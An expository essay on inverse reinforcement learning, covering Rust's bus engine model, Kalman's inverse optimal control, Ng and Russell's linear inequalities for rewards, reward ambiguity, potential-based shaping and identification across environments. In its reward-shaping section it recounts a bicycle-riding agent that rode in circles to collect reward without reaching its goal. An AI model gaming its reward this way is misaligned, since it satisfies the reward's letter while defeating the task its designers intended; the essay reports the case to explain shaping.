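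The estimates explained why Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though they cost about 25% more to replace. According to the fitted model, he perceived monthly running costs as rising by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, against $1.70 on the 1975 buses. At 300,000 miles, a newer bus would cost $225 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine. (Multiplying out Rust's printed estimates gives about $3.91 rather than $3.75, which doesn't affect the argument.) Zurcher's decisions only determine these costs relative to the size of the shocks, so Rust used the known price of a replacement to convert them into dollars.

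The model relies heavily on the shocks. For the 1975 buses, the fitted chance of replacement levels off at about 7% a month, even at 450,000 miles. By the formula above, in a month with average shocks, keeping such an engine is worth about $1,900 more than replacing it, so Zurcher replaces it only when the shocks outweigh that difference. To make the computation feasible, Rust also assumed that, given the mileage, one month's shocks are unrelated to the next month's. That is doubtful for a machine, because a worn part stays worn. Rust tested the assumption and found no strong evidence against it for the 1975 buses but clear evidence against it for the newer ones. He suspected that lasting differences between individual buses were the cause.

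Rust's model fit Zurcher's decisions worse with a discount factor of 0, which means ignoring the future, than with 0.9999. If he did ignore it, a gap that large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time for the newer buses and 5% for the 1975 ones. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved some discrepancies in how Rust's data had been processed and obtained essentially the same p-values. But Rust could not estimate the discount factor precisely. Lowering it to 0.98 barely changed the fit, because less patience and a higher replacement cost both postpone replacements.

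Several cost curves fitted the data about equally well and disagreed only above 300,000 miles, a mileage few buses had reached. Rust chose among them partly by asking Zurcher, who picked the curves under which the chance of replacement flattens out at 7 or 8% after 350,000 miles.

Rust wanted to estimate the costs so that he could predict decisions under conditions that had not yet occurred. Engine prices had hardly changed in the ten years of data, so fitting replacements to prices statistically would have shown almost nothing about demand at other prices. With those estimates, he could change the engine price in the model, solve Zurcher's problem again and calculate how many engines Zurcher would buy.

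### Do people obey Bellman's principle?

Russell cited a later work, Rust's *Do People Behave According to Bellman's Principle of Optimality* (1992), which first circulated as a Hoover Institution working paper. The principle requires that, whatever someone has done so far, the rest of their plan be the best one from their current position. Rust's question can't be answered without restricting the reward, because if the reward is zero everywhere, every plan satisfies the principle. Economists know this difficulty well. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) cite Rust for the result that models of this type are "generically not identified".

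In a laboratory, the experimenter can get round this by paying people according to a known rule, as Carbone and Hey (1999) did in *A Test of the Principle of Optimality*. In *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004) gave people a difficult problem with uncertain outcomes and sorted them by the decision rules they seemed to use. They found three types, "Near Rational", "Fatalist" and "Confused". This is a problem for anyone who assumes that the agent is optimising, though Rust had given a reason in 1987 to prefer Zurcher to laboratory subjects. People in experiments often have little at stake and little time to learn, whereas Zurcher had been maintaining buses for over twenty years and had a job to keep. Houser and colleagues partly answered that objection by letting their subjects practise before playing for money, but the subjects still had far less experience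 than Zurcher.

### Kalman and the optimal controller

Control engineers design rules that hold a machine or process near a target. Normally they write down a cost and derive the rule that minimises it. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) defines inverse optimal control as the reverse problem of finding the cost that makes a given rule optimal, and credits Kalman with the first detailed analysis. For systems with linear dynamics, he asked which linear rules are optimal for some quadratic cost.

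A chemical reactor shows how this works in one dimension. Let $x$ be the number of degrees above the target temperature. The reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so without cooling the deviation grows at the rate $ax$, with $a$ positive. The controller changes the heat supply by $u$, and its rule is to cool in proportion to the deviation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + u, \qquad u = -kx.$$

The cost is the integral of $q x^2 + r u^2$ over time, where $q$ is the weight on deviations and $r$, which must be positive, is the weight on control effort. The standard solution of the forward problem gives the best $k$ for any $q$ and $r$. Turning it round gives

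$$\frac{q}{r} = k(k - 2a).$$

With $a = 1$, a gain $k$ of 3 is optimal when deviations weigh three times as much as effort. A gain of 2 is optimal when deviations have no weight and the only aim is to stabilize the system with as little effort as possible. A gain of 1.5 would need $q/r = -0.75$, which would mean rewarding deviations from the target.

A gain of 1.5 brings the reactor back to its target, as does any gain above 1, but it is never optimal. To see why, suppose the reactor starts one degree too hot. With a gain of $k$, the squared deviation adds up to $1/(2(k-1))$ over time, and the squared effort adds up to $k^2/(2(k-1))$.

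| Gain $k$ | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A gain of 2 is better than 1.5 on both counts, so no choice of weights can justify 1.5. Choosing between 2 and 3 involves a trade-off, and the better choice depends on the weights.

Kalman's general condition covers systems with many state variables and a single control. It requires that the feedback never amplify a disturbance, however fast or slow the disturbance oscillates. For a disturbance of frequency $\omega$, the reactor meets the condition when

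$$\left|1 + \frac{k}{i\omega - a}\right| \ge 1,$$

which simplifies to $(k-a)^2 \ge a^2$. For a positive gain that is the same as $k \ge 2a$, the bound found above. An engineer can therefore tell whether a controller is optimal for some quadratic cost by measuring how it responds to disturbances, without ever writing the cost down. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) puts the condition to work on recorded demonstrations, using it to restrict which linear controllers may be fitted to them.

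Like Afriat's problem, Kalman's has a trivial solution. If $q$ and $r$ are both zero, every controller is optimal, so $r$ has to be positive. Sargent's firm also has a quadratic objective and follows a linear rule, so he was in effect solving Kalman's problem with noisy data in place of a known controller.

### How Russell's problem compares

| | What the observer knows | What the observer seeks | How noise enters | What the answer is for |
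|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Prices and purchases | A utility function, if any fits | It doesn't | Testing and using the theory of demand |
| Structural estimation (Rust) | States and decisions, from which the economist also estimates the dynamics | The costs in the agent's objective | As shocks that only the agent sees | Predicting decisions when prices or policies change |
| Inverse optimal control (Kalman) | The dynamics and the complete control rule | A quadratic cost | It doesn't | Finding out which controllers can be optimal |
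| Russell's 1998 statement | Behaviour in varied circumstances, with sensory inputs if needed and a model if available | A reward function | Not mentioned | Models of human and animal behaviour |

The last entry in the table comes from Arora and Doshi. They also credit Russell with the argument that a reward function transfers better than a policy, as it did for the driver whose coast road was closed. The argument was new to machine learning, but economists had long relied on it. Rust, for example, kept running costs fixed when he predicted how demand would change with the price of an engine.

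Economists and the first Berkeley researchers treated noise differently. According to the Indian Institute of Science slides, one of the main differences between the fields is that IRL takes the reward as deterministic, with no hidden component. If Zurcher had once replaced an engine at 100,000 miles and once kept one at the same mileage, a deterministic model could fit both decisions only if he was indifferent between the two actions. Rust's model gives both actions some probability at every mileage, so no single decision can contradict it. Later IRL researchers moved towards the economists on this point. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that a popular version of IRL, in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, leads to the same choice formula as Rust's shocks.

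Russell's mention of sensory inputs has no counterpart in Rust's bus study. Zurcher knew things that Rust could not observe, such as whether a service bay was free, and the shocks in Rust's model account for them. Russell's wording allows for an agent that is missing information, such as a bee that knows less about the yellow flowers in front of it than the experimenter who filled them.

Ng and Russell were not the first to infer an objective from behaviour in an MDP, since Rust had already done so with Zurcher's problem, but they allowed a more general reward. Kalman looked only for quadratic costs. Rust assumed a replacement cost and a running cost that depends on mileage, and kept that structure even in his most flexible version, which had a separate running cost for each of the 90 mileage bands. Ng and Russell allowed any reward on the states of any finite MDP. They described the whole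 set of rewards that fit a given policy, and then needed a rule for choosing among them. Economists would use Zurcher's recovered costs to predict what he will do next, whereas Ng and Russell wanted, among other things, to give the recovered reward to a machine so that it could do the task itself.

### Is "inverse reinforcement learning" the wrong name?

In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues for the older name, inverse optimal control. He points out that the observer usually knows the dynamics, as in the driver's case, and so is solving the inverse of optimal control. He finds the newer name "somewhat misleading" and also wants to keep the link to Kalman's work.

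He is mostly right about the algorithms of 2000. Two of the three take the transition probabilities as given. The third works from trajectories but must also evaluate other policies, so the Indian Institute of Science slides assume access to the environment to test any policy. That access requires less than full knowledge of the dynamics, but more than a recording of someone else's behaviour.

The objection is weaker against Russell's 1998 statement, which includes a model of the environment only "if available". Some later authors separate the two terms by whether the dynamics are known. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* uses "inverse optimal control" when they are and "inverse reinforcement learning" when they aren't. Arora and Doshi also allow that the learner may not know the expert's transition probabilities. The term "inverse optimal control"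 can be confusing too, because Arora and Doshi use it for learning the expert's rule for acting, whereas Kalman started with the rule and looked for the cost function.

The name Russell chose, inverse reinforcement learning, also suits his subject, because the neuroscientists and animal psychologists he cited described animals as reinforcement learners and he wanted to find the reward in their models. Taken literally, though, the name describes inferring the reward from how an animal's behaviour changes as it learns. A bee on its first visits to a new patch of flowers has not yet found its best policy, and an observer who assumes that it has will mistake its inexperience for a preference. Neither the 1998 statement, which assumes that the agent is already optimising, nor the algorithms of 2000 deal with an agent that is still learning.

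## Which reward functions make an observed policy optimal?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell consider an agent that has finished learning and follows one fixed policy. When the environment has finitely many states, the reward functions that make this policy optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

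### The theorem

The first move is to rename the actions. An agent may turn left in the hall and right in the kitchen, but the names of actions have no meaning of their own, so the observer can call both of these $a_1$. Once the observer has done this in every state, the policy is simply "always take $a_1$", and the other labels stand for what the agent could have done instead. With this naming, the policy is optimal exactly when

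$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

for every action $a$ other than $a_1$. The symbols are:

- $R$ is the unknown, a column of $n$ numbers, one reward for each of the $n$ states.
- $P_a$ is an $n \times n$ table. Its row for state $s$ lists the probabilities $P_{sa}(s')$ of moving from $s$ to each state after action $a$, so every row adds up to 1.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the exponent $-1$ denotes a matrix inverse.
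- $\succeq 0$ means that every component of the result is at least zero. There is one component per state.

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) restates the theorem in this form and stresses that the condition is necessary and sufficient. A reward makes the policy optimal exactly when it satisfies all the inequalities.

### Deriving it from the Bellman equations

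For a fixed policy there is one Bellman equation per state. Stacking them into a column gives

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (I - \gamma P_{a_1})\,V = R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

The last step needs the inverse to exist. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a series:

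$$(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} = I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$$

The entries of $P_{a_1}^t$ are the probabilities of being in each state after $t$ steps, so they never exceed 1. Since $\gamma^t$ shrinks geometrically, the sum converges. The entry of the inverse in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$ by an agent that starts in $s$, where a visit $t$ steps ahead counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit. Multiplying the visits to each state by its reward and adding the results gives the value of $s$, as in the earlier comparison with a shopper's basket.

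The policy is optimal when no other action has a higher Q-value in any state:

$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{sa_1}(s')\,V(s') \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\,V(s').$$

$R(s)$ and the factor $\gamma$ appear on both sides and cancel, leaving $P_{a_1} V \succeq P_a V$ for all states at once. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives the theorem. This means the agent's own action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to, where the values are calculated as if the agent keeps taking $a_1$ afterwards.

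Cancelling $\gamma$ requires $\gamma > 0$. When $\gamma = 0$, only the reward for the current state counts, and the agent's action cannot change that state, so every policy is optimal for every reward function.

The derivation relies on the fact that a policy is optimal if and only if no single-action deviation improves on it. For the easy direction, lecture slides in Tel Aviv University's *Algorithms* show that if some action beats the policy's own action in state $s$, taking it on every visit to $s$ yields a better policy. For the other direction, suppose the agent follows any rival policy for $N$ steps before returning to $a_1$. The last of these steps is a single deviation, so replacing it with $a_1$ does not lower the total reward. The same then holds for the step before it, and so on back to the first, so following the rival for $N$ steps does not beat the policy. Following the rival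 forever changes only rewards discounted by at least $\gamma^N$, which become negligible as $N$ grows.

### Three rooms

An agent lives in three rooms with rewards $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$. In any room it has three actions, "go to room 1", "go to room 2" and "go to room 3", and each works with certainty. (Going to the room it is already in means staying there.) The agent always goes to room 3, so that action is $a_1$. If $a$ is "go to room 1", the two tables are

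$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After one step the agent is in room 3 and stays there, so every power of $P_{a_1}$ equals $P_{a_1}$ itself, and the series adds up to

$$(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\\[2pt] 0&1&\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\\[2pt] 0&0&\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \end{pmatrix}.$$

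If $\gamma = 0.9$, the top row is 1, 0, 9, because an agent starting in room 1 visits it once, never visits room 2, and has a discounted total of 9 visits to room 3.

Every row of $P_{a_1} - P_a$ is $(-1, 0, 1)$. Multiplying it by the inverse subtracts the top row from the bottom row, and since $\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1$, the result is again $(-1, 0, 1)$. The condition is therefore $R_3 - R_1 \ge 0$. The same calculation for "go to room 2" gives $R_3 - R_2 \ge 0$. The agent's policy is optimal exactly when

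$$R_3 \ge R_1 \quad \text{and} \quad R_3 \ge R_2,$$

whatever the discount factor, as long as it is above zero.

For rewards of 2, 5 and 6, the values of rooms 1, 2 and 3 are 56, 59 and 60 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and 8, 11 and 12 when $\gamma = 0.5$. In both cases, rooms 1 and 2 are worth 4 and 1 less than room 3. An agent that visits room 1 loses reward only for the one step it spends there, because it can return to room 3 on the next.

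The discount factor usually does matter. The driver from the first section has a real choice only at the junction, so the theorem gives a single inequality that isn't trivially true:

$$R_{\text{coast 1}} + \gamma R_{\text{coast 2}} \;\ge\; R_{\text{motorway}} + \gamma R_{\text{home}}.$$

Each side of the inequality covers the two steps on which the routes differ, after which the driver is at home either way. With rewards of 1 for home, 0 for the motorway and $c$ for each stretch of coast road, the inequality reduces to the earlier bound, $c \ge \gamma/(1+\gamma)$. That bound depends on the values the observer assumed for the other rewards. If being at home were worth 2 instead of 1, the bound on $c$ would double.

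### What does a strict inequality add?

The theorem allows the agent to be indifferent between actions. If all three rooms have a reward of 6, always going to room 3 is optimal, but so is moving at random. If the inequality is strict ($>$ instead of $\ge$) for every state and every other action, then always taking $a_1$ is the only optimal policy, as Komanduru and Honorio note. In the three rooms, this means $R_3 > R_1$ and $R_3 > R_2$. If equality holds in even one state, the agent could switch to the tied action there and lose nothing.

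Some policies can never pass the strict test. Suppose an agent can stay in its current room or move to the only other room, and it always moves. Moving is optimal in each room only if the other room is at least as valuable, so the two rooms must have equal value. This forces $R_1 = R_2$, which makes staying just as good as moving.

Rewards on states alone cannot describe an agent that simply likes to move. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) allows rewards on pairs of state and action. The immediate rewards then no longer cancel, and the condition becomes

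$$R(s,a_1) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{sa_1}(s')\,V(s') \;\ge\; R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\,V(s').$$

A reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying makes pacing the unique best policy.

### A cone of rewards

A reward function can be viewed as a point in a space with one dimension per state. Each inequality in the theorem restricts the rewards to one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone. Doubling a reward in the cone or adding two rewards in the cone gives another reward in it.

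In the three-room example, the cone is a wedge between the planes $R_3 = R_1$ and $R_3 = R_2$, which meet at 120 degrees along the line where all three rewards are equal. The wedge fills a third of the space because each of the three rooms has the highest reward in an equal share of it. Watching the agent therefore rules out two-thirds of the possible reward functions but leaves infinitely many. The next section explains why further watching doesn't identify the true one.

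Komanduru and Honorio also described this geometry in their 2019 paper, and sorted IRL problems into three regimes. In one, no reward except zero makes the policy optimal. No problem falls in that regime when rewards depend only on states, because a reward of 1 everywhere gives every policy the same total, so every inequality holds with equality. The other two regimes separate policies like pacing, which can at best tie with others, from policies that some reward makes strictly best.

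The theorem tests a reward that somebody proposes. It is also possible to generate the rewards directly. Choose any value for each state, subject only to $P_{a_1}V \succeq P_a V$, and set $R = V - \gamma P_{a_1}V$. When rewards can depend on actions, even that restriction disappears. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits this explicit description to Metelli and colleagues in 2021 and derives a version for tasks of fixed length. In the notation used here, every suitable reward has the form

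$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\,V(s') - A(s,a),$$

where $V$ is arbitrary and $A$, the loss from choosing $a$, is zero for the agent's own action and at least zero for the others. With $V = 0$ and a loss of 1 for every other action, the agent in the three rooms gets 0 for going to room 3 and $-1$ for going anywhere else.

### Why linearity makes the problem computable

In the forward problem, the value of a state depends on a maximum over actions, and the best action changes abruptly as the reward changes. In the inverse problem, the observer already knows which action the agent takes, so there is no maximum to take, and the state values are a fixed matrix multiplied by $R$. A computer can calculate that matrix once, without knowing the reward.

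The number of inequalities is also manageable. With ten states and four actions there are thirty, three for each state. The Indian Institute of Science slides instead require the observed policy to do at least as well as every other policy, and note that the number of constraints can then grow exponentially. In the same example there are about a million rival policies, and each needs ten inequalities, one per starting state. Both formulations describe the same set of rewards, but only the shorter one is practical to write out in full.

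The theorem let Ng and Russell use linear programming, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives this as the reason the theorem matters. Linear programming also needs a linear quantity to maximise, or one that can be rewritten as linear, and the theorem does not determine which quantity to choose.

### What the theorem assumes

The observer must know the dynamics, just as the driver's observer had to know about the roadworks. If the doors marked "room 1" all actually open into room 2, the agent's behaviour implies only $R_3 \ge R_2$.

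Smaller errors matter less if the policy is best by a clear margin. Komanduru and Honorio studied an observer who estimates the transition probabilities from recorded moves. They scaled the reward so that its absolute values sum to 1 and wrote $\beta$ for the smallest gap in the theorem's inequalities. If no coefficient in the estimated inequalities is off by more than $\beta/2$, their method finds a reward that also makes the policy optimal under the true dynamics. The number of observations their guarantee requires grows as $1/\beta^2$. For the pacing agent, $\beta$ is zero, so no finite amount of data is enough.

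The observer must also know the discount factor. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) drops this assumption and looks for compatible pairs of rewards and discount factors. In the driver's inequality, $\gamma$ multiplies $R_{\text{coast 2}}$ and $R_{\text{home}}$, so when $\gamma$ is unknown, the inequality contains products of unknowns and is no longer linear.

In this setting, both the agent and the observer see the full state. An agent that can't tell which room it is in acts on a belief about where it is, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the inequalities to a class of such problems, in which an agent gathers evidence and decides when to stop, and the observer compares its behaviour across several environments. Infinitely many states are a problem even with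 full observation, because the theorem has a row for each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) replaces the matrix inverse with the series above and builds the reward from basis functions, which are simple functions added together in different proportions.

The theorem also needs the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never enters. In the three rooms this makes no difference. An agent that starts in room 3 and stays there shows that $R_3$ is at least as large as the other two, because it has the same choices in every room. But suppose a driver always takes the coast road and would miss the exit for home if ever on the motorway. Every drive that happens may be optimal, yet the policy fails the test for any reward that makes missing the exit a mistake. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem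 in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* by comparing the discounted visits that policies make from a given starting point, so a state that the agent never reaches adds nothing to its total. The rewards that fit still form a cone, which they cut down by requiring non-negative rewards that sum to 1.

Finally, the agent must be optimal in every state. Kim and colleagues relax this requirement by letting the observer specify how far each agent may fall short of the best total reward. This allowance is a constant in the inequalities, which remain linear in the reward.

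## Why can behaviour not single out one reward function?

The agent always goes to room 3, so the observer of the three rooms already knows its whole policy. That policy implies only that $R_3 \ge R_1$ and $R_3 \ge R_2$, and watching for longer adds no further constraints. Infinitely many rewards satisfy both inequalities. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. It has several sources, some of them harmless.

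A constant reward, such as 0 or 6 in every room, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves its optimal policies unchanged in any environment. For example, adding 5 to every room's reward raises each policy's discounted total by $5/(1-\gamma)$, and doubling all the rewards doubles every total, so the policies keep the same ranking.

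Three candidates for the rewards of rooms 1, 2 and 3 are (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.9, 1) and (0, −10, 1). All of them make room 3 the best place to be, so all of them fit the observed behaviour. If room 3 is then closed, an agent with the rewards (0, 0, 1) doesn't care which of the other rooms it ends up in, one with (0, 0.9, 1) settles in room 2, and one with (0, −10, 1) settles in room 1. The observer could not have detected these differences while room 3 was open.

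Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, named the two kinds of ambiguity. They call two rewards on the same states behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same optimal policies in every environment, whatever its actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Ambiguity between equivalent rewards is *representational*, and they regard it as a matter of units, like counting in dollars or cents. Ambiguity between rewards that would produce different optimal policies in some other environment is *experimental*.

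They also proved a simple test for equivalence. It rescales each function's rewards to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the smallest reward from all of them and then dividing by the largest result. Two non-constant reward functions are equivalent exactly when this gives the same list for both. The three candidates become (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.9, 1) and (0.91, 0, 1), so no two are equivalent.

No experiment can rule out a constant reward, because an agent that gets the same reward everywhere may do anything, including act exactly like an agent that prefers room 3. Amin and Singh therefore count a method as successful if it finds the right equivalence class whenever the true reward is not constant.

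### Rewards for moves, and the 1999 theorem

Amin and Singh's test covers rewards that depend only on the state. If a reward can also depend on the action and the next state, another kind of change to it never affects behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell described this change in their 1999 paper on reward shaping.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

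Course slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the bug with a short chain of states. Each step earns $-1$, and reaching the goal earns 100. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward and then back earns $-1+3-1 = 1$. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever earns more than one that goes to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip earns $-2$, as it did before the bonus.

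The repair works because the bonus is now a difference between two heights. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the term

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this term does not change which policies are optimal. This holds for any transition probabilities, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. For the result to hold without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end state where rewards stop, and that state must have a potential of zero.

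The proof is short. Along any trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent's second move subtracts the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that its first move added, and later terms cancel in the same way until only the potential of the starting state is left to subtract. The agent's choices can't change that state, so every policy's value in a state $s$ drops by the same $\Phi(s)$. Every Q-value in $s$ drops by that amount too, so the differences between actions stay the same. A nearly optimal policy stays just as close to the optimum.

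Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave's *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) compares this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another doesn't depend on the path. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus had already established a result similar to the 1999 one in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

### Is any other added term safe?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities and wants an added term that can't change the optimal policies, the term must have the form above.

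The reason is easiest to see when the agent can choose freely among the possible moves. Start with a reward of zero, so that every policy is optimal. A safe term $F$ has to keep every policy optimal when it is the only reward. Let $V$ be the value function under $F$ alone. No move can then be better than another, so every move from $s$ to $s'$ satisfies

$$F(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') = V(s).$$

Rearranging gives $F = V(s) - \gamma V(s')$, which is the 1999 formula with $\Phi = -V$.

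The original converse assumed that any state might follow any other, but a designer may know that some transitions are impossible. A maze designer, for example, may not know where the walls will go but does know that nobody will jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds under a much weaker condition, which is that wherever two different next states are possible, there are two different actions that could lead to them.

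"Safe" here means harmless for every original reward and every environment that the designer can't rule out. For one known reward, many other additions are also harmless. For example, adding the reward to itself just doubles it. For one known environment, even more are harmless, such as replacing (0, 0, 1) with (0, 0.9, 1), which changes nothing while room 3 is open.

The theorem fits poorly with the IRL paper of 2000, which puts rewards on states alone. Suppose that in the three rooms, with $\gamma = 0.9$, room 3 has a potential of 1 and the others have 0. Going from room 1 to room 3 adds 0.9 to the reward, staying in room 3 subtracts 0.1, and leaving it subtracts 1. The reward now depends on where the agent goes, so three numbers, one per room, cannot express it. Here, only potentials that are equal in every room keep the reward on states, and they just add a constant to it.

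Where the agent has no choice, shaping can still occur. The driver on the coast road always goes from the first stretch to the second. Suppose each stretch gives the driver a reward of 2. An observer could subtract 2 from the second stretch and add $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ to the first, giving rewards of 3.8 and 0, and the coast road would be just as good a choice at the junction. This is potential shaping with $\Phi = 2$ on the second stretch.

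The observer's version of the rewards predicts the driver's route correctly only while the roads stay the same. Suppose the council opens a slip road from the first stretch straight home, where the driver earns 1 per step. The real driver values the second stretch at $2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 11$ and home at 10, so he carries on along the coast. In the observer's version the second stretch is worth only 9, so he should take the slip road. The prediction is wrong because the 1.8 belonged to the move from the first stretch to the second, and the observer credited it to the first stretch itself. The driver now gets it whichever road he takes, so it no longer makes up for the second stretch's lower value when he chooses between them.

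### Watching the agent in several environments

If room 3 had been closed, the agent's behaviour would have ruled out at least one of the three candidates. An agent that then settles in room 2 can't have the rewards (0, −10, 1), and one that settles in room 1 can't have (0, 0.9, 1). In 1998 Russell had asked for behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", and Amin and Singh worked out how much an observer can learn about the reward from that variety. They assume that the reward is a function of the state, and that the observer can build any environment on the agent's states, with any transition probabilities, and see the full optimal policy in each.

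The observer first finds the agent's best and worst states by elimination. In each experiment, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair, which eliminates half the candidates. Then, in every other state, the observer makes the agent choose between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise.

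With rewards of (0, 0.9, 1), the agent in room 2 accepts the gamble as long as $\alpha$ is below 0.1. The observer can find this threshold by repeatedly testing the value halfway between one the agent accepts and one it refuses, and seven such tests locate it to within 0.01. A single environment can offer a different gamble in every state, so this stage needs no more environments when there are more states. For 100 states, about 21 environments are enough, with seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles. The number grows as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states and an error of $\varepsilon$.

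Amin and Singh admit that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings. They also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. In one illustration, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. The only reward might be on $x$, or there might also be a smaller reward on another square, $y$, which lies on one of several equally short paths. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent settles for $y$ if $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11, which shows that it values $y$ too.

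Amin and Singh ran simulations on a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried to recover these rewards from a single maze, using the selection rule from the 2000 paper, described in the next section. Across more than a thousand combinations of maze and setting, even the best estimate was off by more than 5 on some square. They got better results by choosing several mazes in turn. Their method picks each new maze so that even the agent's least informative response will rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible. It needs at most a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible plan.

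An observer often can't choose the environments. Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), consider a machine that performs a series of tasks for a person. Each task has its own known reward, such as one for parallel parking. The person adds a private reward that stays the same across tasks, such as one for courtesy towards pedestrians and other drivers. The machine proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal falls short of it by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

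In this setting, two private rewards are equivalent in all tasks only if they differ by a constant. Doubling the private reward can now change behaviour, because the parking reward is in fixed units and a driver who cares twice as much about courtesy will give up more of it to be courteous.

When the tasks come from outside, the machine may never learn the private reward. If the same task comes up every day, it sees one demonstration and can copy it from then on. What Amin and colleagues can limit is the number of mistakes. Their machine keeps track of the rewards that are still possible, inside an ellipsoid, and acts on the one in the centre. Each mistake brings a demonstration that cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, so the volume shrinks by at least a known factor. With private rewards between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

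$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of states minus one. For three rooms and a tolerance of 0.1 per step, that is 48 mistakes, however many tasks there are and whoever chooses them. They also proved that no method can avoid making a number of mistakes that grows as $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the worst case.

I think this is the more useful of the two results for anyone building a machine, because it doesn't require a favourable environment. But it does require a person who notices bad policies and demonstrates optimal ones.

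### Agents that sometimes choose the worse room

An agent that never leaves room 3 provides no information about how it ranks the other two rooms, but one that sometimes leaves does. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume an agent that follows Rust's choice formula because it gets a bonus for varying its choices. It picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus.

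In the three rooms, the formula makes the probability of going to room $j$ proportional to $e^{\gamma R_j/\lambda}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, the three candidates give:

| Rewards of rooms 1, 2, 3 | Moves to room 1 | Moves to room 2 | Moves to room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 22% | 22% | 55% |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| 0, −10, 1 | 29% | 0.004% | 71% |

The observer can now tell them apart without closing any doors. The percentages determine all three rewards up to a constant, if the observer knows $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ and is sure that the rewards depend only on the state.

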